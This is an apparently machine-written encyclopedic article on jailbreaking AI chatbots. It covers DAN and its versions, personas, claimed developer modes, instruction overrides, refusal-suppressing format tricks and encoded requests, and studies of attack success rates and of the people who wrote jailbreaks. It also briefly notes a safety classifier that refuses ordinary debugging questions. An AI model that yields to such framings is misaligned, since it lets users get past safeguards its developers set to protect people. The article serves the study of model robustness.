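# Hand-written and automated jailbreaks of AI language models, and the community that began them

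## What a jailbreak is and how its success is counted

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. Users began writing jailbreaks for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, soon after its release in November 2022, and shared them on social media. From 2023, researchers also built programs that search for jailbreaks. Developers now attack their own models in both ways to find weaknesses, and invite outsiders to do the same. They call this red teaming. Jailbreaks still work after four years of red teaming, and Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an announcement about its Claude Fable 5 model, that making any model fully robust to them is probably impossible.

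### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text in pretraining, when its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing. The model picks up whatever that writing contains, including much that the developer would not want in an answer. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to decline some of them. In safety training, people or other models typically compare candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the preferred ones.

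A model trained to refuse harmful requests still has the harmful knowledge. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) base their definition of a jailbreak on this in *Jailbroken*. Given a prompt P that asks for something the model has learned to avoid, an attacker submits a modified prompt P′ in the hope of getting an on-topic answer to P. Refusal is a learned response to certain inputs, so the attacker looks for a version of the request that does not trigger it.

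A company that builds an application on a model can add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's message. It may set a tone or a task and include rules about what to decline. The system prompt and the user's message reach the model as one stream of text, and only training makes the model give more weight to the company's instructions. The taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from NIST, the US standards institute, describes jailbreaks in which the user's own instructions override the system prompt (NIST, 2025).

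Many developers also run safety classifiers, separate and usually smaller models that screen inputs or outputs and block what they flag. A jailbreak must then get the main model to comply and get the exchange past the classifier. A weak classifier is easier to evade because, as Wei and colleagues pointed out, a filter that cannot read an encoded message cannot flag it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an input that narrowly evades them gets help only with routine work. Anthropic concedes that programmers with ordinary debugging questions get needless refusals as a result. The company also lists access controls and offline monitoring as safeguards. Monitoring looks for misuse after the fact, so a jailbreak can work and still be detected later.

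A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal jailbreak uses one technique to unlock a whole class of refused requests. A jailbreak's breadth is one of four factors in Anthropic's proposed severity scale.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", objects to its common use as another word for jailbreaking. In *Prompt injection*, Willison reserves the term for attacks on applications that paste untrusted text into the same prompt as trusted instructions. For example, a stranger might email someone whose AI assistant reads their messages, and include instructions to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the attack harms its owner, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and gets the model to break a rule set by its developer.

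Sources use the term "prompt injection" differently. NIST counts some of a user's own prompts as "direct" prompt injection and calls the email case "indirect". CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also calls the indirect kind agent hijacking. Restricting the term to instructions hidden in data separates it from jailbreaking, and the distinction matters in practice. Forwarding sales figures is not forbidden in itself, so a filter trained on known jailbreaks may miss an injected instruction to do so. The two attacks can overlap. Willison notes that injected instructions can serve as a jailbreak when an application keeps its safety rules in the system prompt, and that jailbreaking techniques can break defences against injection.

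### Who does the searching

Most jailbreaks are found by a search that repeats three steps, which are trying an input, looking at the response and changing the input. In a manual jailbreak a person does this, while in an automated jailbreak a program proposes, scores and revises the inputs. NIST describes two main kinds of automated attack. Optimisation-based attacks alter the input to raise a numerical score, such as the probability that the response opens with a word of agreement. Model-based attacks use a second language model as the attacker and a judge to score each response, and the scores guide the next attempt.

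Many attacks combine handwritten and automated parts. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) wrote a prompt template by hand and used a program to refine a string of characters at its end. Against Llama-2-Chat-7B, an older open model from Meta, the template alone succeeded on 0% of 50 harmful requests. Adding the refined string raised this to 50%, and starting the refinement from strings that had worked on easier requests raised it to 100%. Crescendo began as a manual multi-turn attack, which spreads over a conversation, whereas a single-turn attack fits in one message. Its inventors later had a language model write the turns. Wei and colleagues designed most of their attacks themselves but had GPT-4 pick out the sensitive words for one of them.

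The information a search can use depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. Black-box access, which is what people at a chat window have, only lets the attacker send inputs and read the outputs. Some commercial services also return the probabilities of the words the model might have chosen, which was enough for the program of Andriushchenko and colleagues. A program that needs gradients cannot attack a closed model directly, but its operator can run it on a model with public weights and then try the result on the closed one. NIST lists this as a feasible route, so keeping a model's weights secret gives only limited protection.

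### Why safety training fails

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and most later research on the subject starts from them. They call the first competing objectives. Training rewards a model for following instructions, continuing text plausibly and staying safe, among other things, and a prompt can bring these goals into conflict. In their running example, GPT-4 refused to say which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign, but answered when the prompt also told it to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The formatting instruction looks harmless, so instruction training favours following it, and a refusal is unlikely to come after an eager opening.

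The researchers tested whether the opening mattered by trying different versions on 32 harmful prompts from the developers' own red-teaming. Against GPT-4, the eager opening worked on 22% of the prompts, and a plain greeting in its place worked on 6%. The unmodified prompts worked 3% of the time. These percentages represent only seven, two and one successes, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. A related attack that forbade the usual refusal phrases worked on 25% of the prompts, and on none when the researchers reversed its rules.

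The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more than safety training does. Base64 is a standard way to write data as letters and digits, and large models learn to read it from web text. Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in plain English but answered it when it was written in Base64, presumably because safety training had never included a refusal in that form. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand encoded requests, which made it safer than GPT-4 in this respect. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix the problem, since safety training has to cover each new ability.

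They had no access to these models' training data and said that their confirmation was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the pair a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for failure insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually. The two explanations are also hard to separate. The strongest single attack in *Jailbroken* worked on 94% of the prompts against GPT-4, but it combined techniques of both kinds, so its success does not show which kind was responsible.

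### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. A judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether each response counts as a jailbreak, so the judge's mistakes affect the rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that published figures usually give the share of harmful requests for which the attacker got an answer, although the name suggests a share of attacks. Researchers choose their own rules for combining the results of multiple attempts.

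Let p be the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds. The per-attempt attack success rate (ASR) is the average of p over all requests. The per-request ASR with a budget of K attempts is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, all K attempts at a request fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

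Suppose an attack succeeds in 5% of attempts. An attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20), and a 92% chance in 50. A much weaker attack, which succeeds in 1% of attempts, also reaches 64% after 102 attempts. A report could therefore give the same attack a success rate of 5% or 64%, depending on whether it counts single attempts or sets of 20. A program can make thousands of attempts in the time a person takes to write a few, so a comparison of automated and hand-written attacks that ignores the number of attempts may mostly reflect that difference.

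Published work has made this mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat in which a method that varies the model's sampling settings scored 0.89 and a gradient-based method scored 0.31. The first method could pick its best from 392 responses per request, while the second had only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses highly random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model with about the same number of tries. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the judges differed and many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful. Even so,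 the comparison suggests that the jailbreak itself added little to what repeated attempts could achieve.

The formula also works only if the attempts really differ. A model set to always give its most likely answer will answer the same prompt the same way, so twenty attempts are no more informative than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attempts produced, as a check.

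The average also doesn't show how success is distributed across requests. A 5% rate could mean that every request has a 5% chance of working, or that one request in twenty always works and the rest never do. Twenty independent attempts at each request would raise the success rate to 64% in the first case but leave it at 5% in the second. Real attacks fall between these extremes. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a rival method that scored 46% with one restart and 92% with ten. If every request had a 46% chance, ten independent restarts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so either some requests were much harder than others or the restarts were too similar to count as independent.

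For the same reason, a ranking of attacks at one attempt may not hold at a thousand, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind against GPT-4.1-mini. Testing many attempts is expensive, so researchers try to extrapolate from fewer. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced an attack that makes random changes to a prompt until one version works. It fitted a power law, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts, and used it to forecast results from a tenth of the samples. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the success rate does not rise according to a clean power law, which makes long extrapolations risky.

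Counting a jailbreak as successful if it works at least once suits an attacker who needs a single answer. Someone who wants a dependable tool needs it to work every time, so *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as a success only if all attempts on it succeed. An attack that works in 90% of independent attempts succeeds twenty times in a row only 12% of the time. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes measuring each attack's success rate by running it many times.

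Success can also be counted across several different attacks. Wei and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful on a prompt if any of 28 attacks worked, and by that rule GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both failed on all 32 prompts. No single attack worked on all 32 for either model.

Transferability is how often a jailbreak made for one model also works on another, and the transfer ASR measures it. The figure depends on the denominator. If an attack works on 40 of 100 requests on the model it was made for, and 10 of those 40 jailbreaks also work on a second model, the transfer ASR is 10% of all requests or 25% of the working jailbreaks. Both are reasonable to report. The transfer ASR can also be zero, as it was for a popular role-play prompt that worked on 75% of the requests against GPT-4 but none against Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against that kind of role play.

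A low transfer rate shows that a model resists attacks made for other models, but it may still fall to one made for it. Researchers therefore distinguish static attacks, a fixed set of known prompts, from adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises to beat a particular defence. In CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted existing attacks far better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when red teamers wrote new ones for it. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' summary of that work, *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

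## DAN and the first ChatGPT jailbreaks, 2022 to 2023

### Instruction overrides on GPT-3

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, abandoned its task. Goodside asked it to translate a text into French, but the text was an instruction to ignore the translation task and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model.

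Willison (2022) named the problem the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The name alludes to SQL injection, an attack in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs it. Developers were building GPT-3 applications in a similar way, by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. Goodside suggested marking the user's text as quoted data, but Brian Mastenbrook found a way round that. A few days later, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. Twitter users soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

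Goodside's examples were not jailbreaks, because GPT-3 had no rule against printing a taunt. But ChatGPT's users could use the same trick to try to get around OpenAI's rules.

### ChatGPT's first week

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was free, and Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, called it by far the most accessible interface to this kind of language model. Far more people could now try to get round a model's refusals, which they called jailbreaking, after the practice of removing Apple's restrictions from an iPhone.

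The blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected several methods that were circulating by the end of the first day. People had asked for forbidden information in a story or a poem, as lines for an actor, or as examples of how an AI should not respond. Others told ChatGPT that it was in a "filter improvement mode". Some attempts failed, including one by a user who claimed to need the information to make a novel accurate.

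The post also mentioned signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards. *Testing ways to bypass ChatGPT’s safety features* retested the known methods almost a week after the release and listed one of them, telling ChatGPT to switch to an unsafe mode, as partially patched. That method had worked on 4 December, but in the retest ChatGPT answered that it had no mode other than its default.

### DAN and its versions

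The best-known ChatGPT jailbreak came from a Reddit user called walkerspider, a 22-year-old engineering student who gave reporters only his first name, Walker. Know Your Meme's *What Is ChatGPT Dan?* dates it to 15 December 2022. Walker had been reading a forum where users made ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or talk like a teenage "mean girl", according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). His prompt asked ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", an AI that did not have to follow its makers' rules. His post rose to the top of the forum, and other users began copying the prompt and building on it.

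Getahun (2023) reported in *Breaking ChatGPT* that the prompt took Walker about an hour and a half of testing. Others on the forum were making deliberately "evil" versions of ChatGPT, but Walker said he wanted a neutral one. He thought the prompt only asked the model to drop its preset restrictions, not to produce bad content, and that those restrictions also blocked material that should have been allowed. He told the Post he wanted to see how strict the restrictions were.

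When prompted to act as DAN, ChatGPT produced answers that blamed the CIA for Kennedy's assassination and gave an exact minute at which AI would escape human control. Much of this was made up, and popular versions of the prompt encouraged fabrication by telling ChatGPT to present unverified information and pretend that it could browse the internet. A DAN answer could therefore break OpenAI's rules without revealing any real information that ChatGPT normally withheld. Such answers are still hard to judge. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a jailbreak only if the response answers the original question completely and on topic, but a fluent fabrication can meet that standard.

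Within days, some users found that DAN had begun to refuse certain questions, including some about covid-19, and suspected that OpenAI was closing the loophole. They reworded the prompt until it worked again and numbered the new versions DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. According to Walker, asking ChatGPT to "pretend" eventually stopped helping.

A user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0 on 4 February 2023, according to Vice. It added a points game in which ChatGPT started with 35 points, lost four each time it refused, and would "cease to exist" when it ran out. Users had no way to carry out this threat. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Post that the model was only producing the words most likely to come next. In the human writing it learned from, people threatened with death tend to give in.

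SessionGloomy wrote that the threat could make the model say almost anything. The evidence was mostly what users chose to post, and CNBC's *ChatGPT’s ‘jailbreak’ tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* noted that the prompt did not always work. When Vice's reporters tried it, ChatGPT answered as DAN but still refused to say the worst word it knew. By 7 February, users had posted DAN 6.0 and a shorter version called SAM ("Simple DAN"), and OpenAI appeared to have added more filters.

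Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many of these failures were due to patches. OpenAI updated ChatGPT every week but rarely discussed particular loopholes. ChatGPT's answers also varied from one attempt to the next, so a prompt that worked half the time could look patched after a few unlucky tries. Alex Albert, who ran a collection of jailbreaks, said in VentureBeat's *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch* that jailbreaks usually lasted for some time, and that further fine-tuning or a new model eliminated most of them.

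Many DAN makers were searching by hand for working jailbreaks at the same time, but they kept no count of failures. Reddit users also upvoted entertaining results at least as much as reliable ones. SessionGloomy told Getahun that part of the fun was seeing how popular his post would be compared with those of other DAN makers. The version numbers therefore track what users found worth sharing and don't measure how often the prompts worked.

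### How the hand-written devices work

DAN combined several devices that also appear separately in other early jailbreaks. Most of them exploit the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described.

A persona gives the model a character whose rules differ from its own. The prompt tells the model to stay in character, and refusing would break that instruction. The choice of character also matters. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, suggest that some roles, such as a criminal or an unfiltered AI, are associated with unmoderated speech. A model trained on a lot of fiction about rogue machines has many examples to draw on when playing one.

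A fictional frame moves the request into a story, a play or a thought experiment without asking the model to adopt a persona. Writing fiction is a legitimate task, so the objective of following instructions competes with safety here too. Mismatched generalisation probably contributes, because safety training may have covered a direct question about how to steal a car but not a scene in which one character explains it to another.

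In other prompts, the user claims authority by posing as a developer or announcing that the model is in a test mode where the usual rules are suspended. Developers give models special instructions, and models are trained to obey them. The model cannot check who is typing, so the text is its only evidence for the claim.

An instruction override, as in Goodside's examples, tells the model to ignore what came before. Giarrusso and colleagues class it as a goal conflict, their equivalent of competing objectives. It works best when the rule is just text earlier in the prompt. ChatGPT's refusals came largely from training, which an override cannot delete. This may be why the DAN makers added so much other material to their prompts.

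Instructions about the format of the answer look the most innocent. A prompt may dictate the opening words or forbid common refusal phrases, as in two of the attacks that Wei and colleagues tested. Many DAN prompts asked for two answers, one from ordinary ChatGPT and one from DAN. The model could then refuse in the first answer, but the prompt still required a second.

Nobody tested DAN with its parts removed one at a time, so it is hard to say which parts made it effective. Giarrusso and colleagues later gave 48 students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, and labelled the techniques in the resulting 1,364 conversations. Attacks that used a persona or a fictional or otherwise harmless-looking frame succeeded in 15.1% of conversations, goal conflicts in 11.9% and claims of privilege in 11.0%, compared with 6.4% for plain requests. Most conversations mixed several techniques,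 so these figures do not isolate the effect of any one. DAN prompts worked in 7 of 22 conversations, a high rate for that experiment, but the sample was small and the model was far weaker than the leading ones of 2025.

### Jailbreak Chat

The early blog posts went out of date within days. In early 2023 Albert, then a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, built a website, Jailbreak Chat, to keep a running collection of jailbreaks. He gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added his own. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes how visitors could submit jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. A newsletter followed in February and had about 2,500 subscribers within a month.

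After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Albert told VentureBeat that fewer than 10% of the jailbreaks he had collected for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 worked on it. He gave no counts and did not say how he had tested them, so the figure is only a rough estimate. Metz likewise found that a prompt casting ChatGPT as an evil confidant, which had produced lock-picking instructions from the original model, worked only occasionally on GPT-4.

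Albert had a new jailbreak for GPT-4 within days of its release. He made it in about a day and credited Vaibhav Kumar with part of the inspiration. He said that splitting a request into pieces and nesting one simulation inside another were effective. After the initial idea, the hardest part was making the prompt work for any question. He wanted a universal jailbreak, which is much more useful in a collection than one that unlocks a single answer.

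Researchers later took test prompts from the site. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares automated attacks with a baseline of ten of the site's most popular templates. The templates are 400 to 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes), and many resemble either DAN or AIM, a persona whose name stands for "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian". Visitors voted for these prompts in 2023, so the baseline doesn't show what a skilled person could write against a newer model.

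### Why people did it

Most of the people reporters interviewed said jailbreaking was fun. Albert compared it to unlocking the next level of a video game. Shashank Pandey, a 16-year-old in India who wrote his own jailbreaks, told Pero in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building* that he just wanted to see the results. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society placed jailbreakers in a tradition of playful hacking that goes back to the phone phreaks of the 1950s, who learned to manipulate the telephone system.

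Others objected to the restrictions themselves. The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that ChatGPT had built-in "sociopolitical biases" and that DAN made them easier to expose. Vice saw the filters as a way to suppress the racism and sexism that a model picks up from internet text. The DAN makers who spoke to Getahun still generally agreed that some filters should exist. David Blunk, who wrote DAN 3.0, approved of OpenAI's wish to be responsible but thought the model had become too restrictive.

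Some jailbreakers argued that they were making AI safer. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* argued that the day's successes showed it was futile to train a model to withhold what it can do, because someone will find a way to use any ability it has. Albert thought that a thousand people writing jailbreaks would discover more methods than ten researchers in a laboratory, and that it was better to find the weaknesses now than in five years. He also thought people were overstating the immediate danger from GPT-4.

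The same person could give several of these reasons. SessionGloomy described jailbreaking as both a sort of hobby and a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship", and also worried about what a jailbroken GPT-5 might do. The interviews also leave out people with a reason to keep quiet. Pero cited the security firm Check Point, which had found would-be criminals bypassing ChatGPT's moderation to write phishing messages and malware.

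### OpenAI's response

OpenAI declined to discuss DAN with the Post or Vice, but it visibly kept changing the model. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that the company was treating the chatbot as a "data operation" in which users' jailbreak attempts helped build the guardrails.

By April 2023 OpenAI was more forthcoming. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but would warn, suspend or ban users who kept sending prompts that broke its policies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason for releasing the models. He said the company was considering a bounty programme or a network of red teamers.

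Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled jailbreaking an iPhone as a boy and said it was strange to be on the other side. He thought people jailbroke ChatGPT because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to give them enough control over its behaviour, and that they would have less need to as OpenAI solved this. More control might satisfy someone who wanted ruder jokes or fewer lectures, but it would not satisfy people who enjoyed the puzzle or wanted help that OpenAI had no intention of allowing.

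### DAN prompts on later models

On some later models, a DAN prompt works less well than simply asking. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested DAN, AIM and a "developer mode" prompt on 100 harmful requests. They allowed five attempts per request and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. The results, as percentages of requests, were:

| Model | Plain request | DAN | Developer mode | AIM |
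|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Llama 3 | 16 | 57 | 59 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 33 | 64 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three personas jailbroke Vicuna, an early open-weight model. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, requests with the personas succeeded less often than requests without them, and on GPT-3.5 AIM cut the success rate from 46% to 2%. Luo and Han think that developers have probably trained newer models to resist these fixed personas. If so, adding a persona now makes a harmful request easier for a model to recognize.

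Llama 2 resisted the personas better than Llama 3, so a model's age alone does not explain the pattern. Many open-weight models also remain vulnerable. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tried 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models and found AIM among the three strongest on average.

The other devices vary in how well they still work. In Luo and Han's tests, again with five attempts per request, a prompt that forbade the usual refusal phrases raised the success rate from 7% to 38% on GPT-4o, but only from 5% to 8% on Claude Sonnet 4.

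*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested more recent models by applying six fixed transformations, one of them a DAN-style role play, to 7,826 harmful requests. In 46,956 attempts against each model, the transformations succeeded 80 times against Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Claude Fable 5. Even if the role play accounted for every success, it would have worked on about 1% of the requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of those to Fable 5.

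Franco also had a language model write a new version of each request, using persuasive framings that included role play, hypotheticals and appeals to authority. With one attempt per request and no feedback from the target, this worked on 3.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.4% of those to Fable 5. It worked on 7.6% of requests to the newer Fable 5.1, for which Franco used a different rewriting model.

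## Studies of jailbreak prompts and the people who wrote them

By the spring of 2023, Reddit, Discord and sites such as Jailbreak Chat held hundreds of jailbreaks, enough for researchers to collect and test in bulk. Three groups did so in papers from 2023 and 2024, and a fourth had already interviewed people who were attacking language models by hand. The success rates they measured are out of date because they come from the models of 2023, but their evidence on who wrote jailbreaks and how long the prompts lasted is more useful today.

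### What people posted

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat by hand into ten patterns, grouped into three types. Many prompts combined types. Seventy-six used pretending, which keeps the forbidden question but changes the setting, for example by giving ChatGPT a character to play. Fourteen used privilege escalation, such as a claim that ChatGPT was in a developer mode. Five used attention shifting, which turns the question into another task, such as translating a text or predicting a program's output. Liu and colleagues think pretending was popular because it takes no special knowledge, whereas a translation trick requires knowing two languages.

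Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, found much the same in a larger set. Of their 448 prompts, 359 asked the model to play a role or to simulate a different AI.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built the largest of the three collections for *Do Anything Now*. They searched three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat groups that people join by invitation), three websites and two public datasets. They gathered 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from the posters' own tags. Three people then labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly. The collection is incomplete, since its earliest DAN prompt dates from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after Walker posted the original.

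Many of the prompts were copies or revisions of others. Shen and colleagues scored the similarity of each pair by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into the other. They linked pairs that scored above 0.5, then used a standard algorithm to find groups with more internal links than chance would produce. This gave 131 clusters of similar prompts, which the paper calls "communities". About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts. The 11 larger ones included the early DAN prompts, a "developer mode" family and a family of prompts requiring profanity in every sentence.

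Because the method compares wording, the same trick in different words can end up in different clusters. "DAN" is among the top keywords of four of the 11 large clusters. There are therefore probably far fewer than 131 distinct methods.

### How well the prompts worked in 2023

Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy ruled out, from malware to legal advice. They chose five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters and put every question to each model five times with every prompt, which made 107,250 attempts per model. A response counted as a success only if it answered the question. The results, as percentages of attempts, were:

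| Model | No jailbreak | Average of 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4 | 44.2 | 68.5 | 99.9 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8 | 55.5 | 91.0 |
| ChatGLM | 59.7 | 68.1 | 97.3 |
| Vicuna | 47.7 | 65.6 | 95.0 |
| Dolly | 85.7 | 87.0 | 93.9 |

The figures in the first column are high partly because the policy prohibited many questions that the models answered anyway. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the political lobbying questions, but fewer than 15% of the questions in six other scenarios, including fraud, malware and hate speech. Across those six, the average jailbreak prompt raised the success rate from about 9% to 60%, which is a better measure of the jailbreaks' effect.

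A jailbreak could also make a model refuse a request it would otherwise have fulfilled. One persona refused to write campaign emails because that was not its character's purpose, although GPT-3.5 wrote them when asked directly.

Most of these prompts were probably written for ChatGPT. On FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing site where posters had to name a target model, 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5. The average prompt raised the success rate on PaLM 2 by less than three percentage points, but a few transferred well. The best one worked there 91% of the time, and five succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

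Liu and colleagues tested their 78 prompts on 40 questions of their own and reported success in 87% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 75% on GPT-4. The questions covered eight forbidden scenarios, but the models never refused questions in two of them (political campaigning and high-risk government decisions). Excluding those two, the success rate on GPT-4 falls to 66%, compared with 5% for the same questions without a jailbreak.

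They also ranked the patterns by success rate. Prompts that asked ChatGPT to simulate a jailbreak succeeded 94% of the time, and those that asked it to predict a program's output succeeded 69% of the time. Judging by the number of attempts, only two prompts used each of these patterns, so the ranking mostly compares a few individual prompts. The 87% rate for character role play is more reliable because it comes from about 70 prompts.

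Yu and colleagues tested prompts from many of the same forums and got much lower success rates, from 20% to 29% depending on the type of prompt, averaged over GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. They counted any response short of an explicit refusal as a success, which should have raised the rates. Harder questions and later versions of the models may each explain part of the gap. The results differ too much to give a single figure for how well hand-written jailbreaks worked in 2023.

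Four of Yu and colleagues' prompts succeeded more than half the time on average across all three models. They altered the strongest, AIM, one part at a time and tested each version only on requests for misinformation. Nobody had run such a test on DAN. Removing either the emphasis on the character's amorality or the instructions never to refuse cut the success rate by almost half. Renaming the characters made little difference, which fits the many DAN variants that differ only in name.

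The two larger studies both found a weak rank correlation between prompt length and success (0.26 for Yu and colleagues, 0.16 for Shen and colleagues), but only the first was significant. Sample size may explain the difference, because Shen and colleagues had only 55 prompts in their main test, too few to reliably detect a correlation that weak.

### The people behind the prompts

Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, and 79% of them did so only once. Only 28 accounts posted them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most prolific, a Discord account, posted 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days, first targeting GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 and Google's Bard as they appeared. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs did most of the sharing. Their data cover accounts, however, and can't be used to identify the owners or their motives.

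For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who wrote jailbreak prompts. They conducted the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with the most active participants in online discussions and asking each to suggest others. The paper thanks Goodside and Willison, among others, by name. The interviewees included researchers and engineers at Microsoft and Google, an artist, students and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. Inie et al. approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to take part.

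Most of them attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another described losing an hour or two to an experiment he had not meant to start. Some made art with the results. Several wanted to expose risks, and one hoped to convince people that OpenAI did not have its models under control. Some also wanted attention on social media or hoped to get a job. A few already worked on professional red teams.

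Many of the people who wrote jailbreak prompts doubted that offensive text, which got most of the press coverage, was the most serious harm. They worried more about misinformation, automated hacking and applications that an attacker could hijack through ordinary language.

None of the participants expressed a wish to do harm, and Inie and colleagues made non-malicious intent part of their definition of the activity, which they named "LLM red teaming". This finding depends heavily on the sample, because they had recruited people who published their attacks openly. They also acknowledged that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview. The study is good evidence about hobbyists and professionals who shared their work, but not about how common they were among everyone writing jailbreaks.

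People in this group borrowed ideas freely and were careful to give credit. One participant who had compiled a list of examples insisted that most were other people's work. Only one recalled being criticised for publicising jailbreaks, and only once. Even professional red teamers built their first toolkits from what Twitter users had posted. Most participants had no system for tracking prompts or results, and much of what the community knew was in scattered screenshots.

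Participants typically spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Inie and colleagues sorted what they did into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Many match the patterns in the prompt collections, such as role play, fictional worlds and encoded text. Others would be hard to find in a collection because they are ways of working, not texts to copy. For instance, participants regenerated an answer until they got a better one, started a new conversation when the old one went wrong, or asked for slightly more at each turn. A test that pastes a saved prompt in front of a question leaves out these ways of working, so it probably underestimates what the same person could have done interactively.

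### Beginners and experts

Yu and colleagues also watched people write jailbreaks. They recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT before and divided them equally into "novices" and "experts" according to how they rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking. Everyone had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible, and could try as often as they liked. Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

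Most novices (39 of 46) began by asking directly for the story, as did 11 of the experts. These requests all failed. So did the small changes that 21 novices tried next, such as telling the model to override its restrictions. Many novices then worked out disguises similar to those already circulating online, though nobody had shown them examples.

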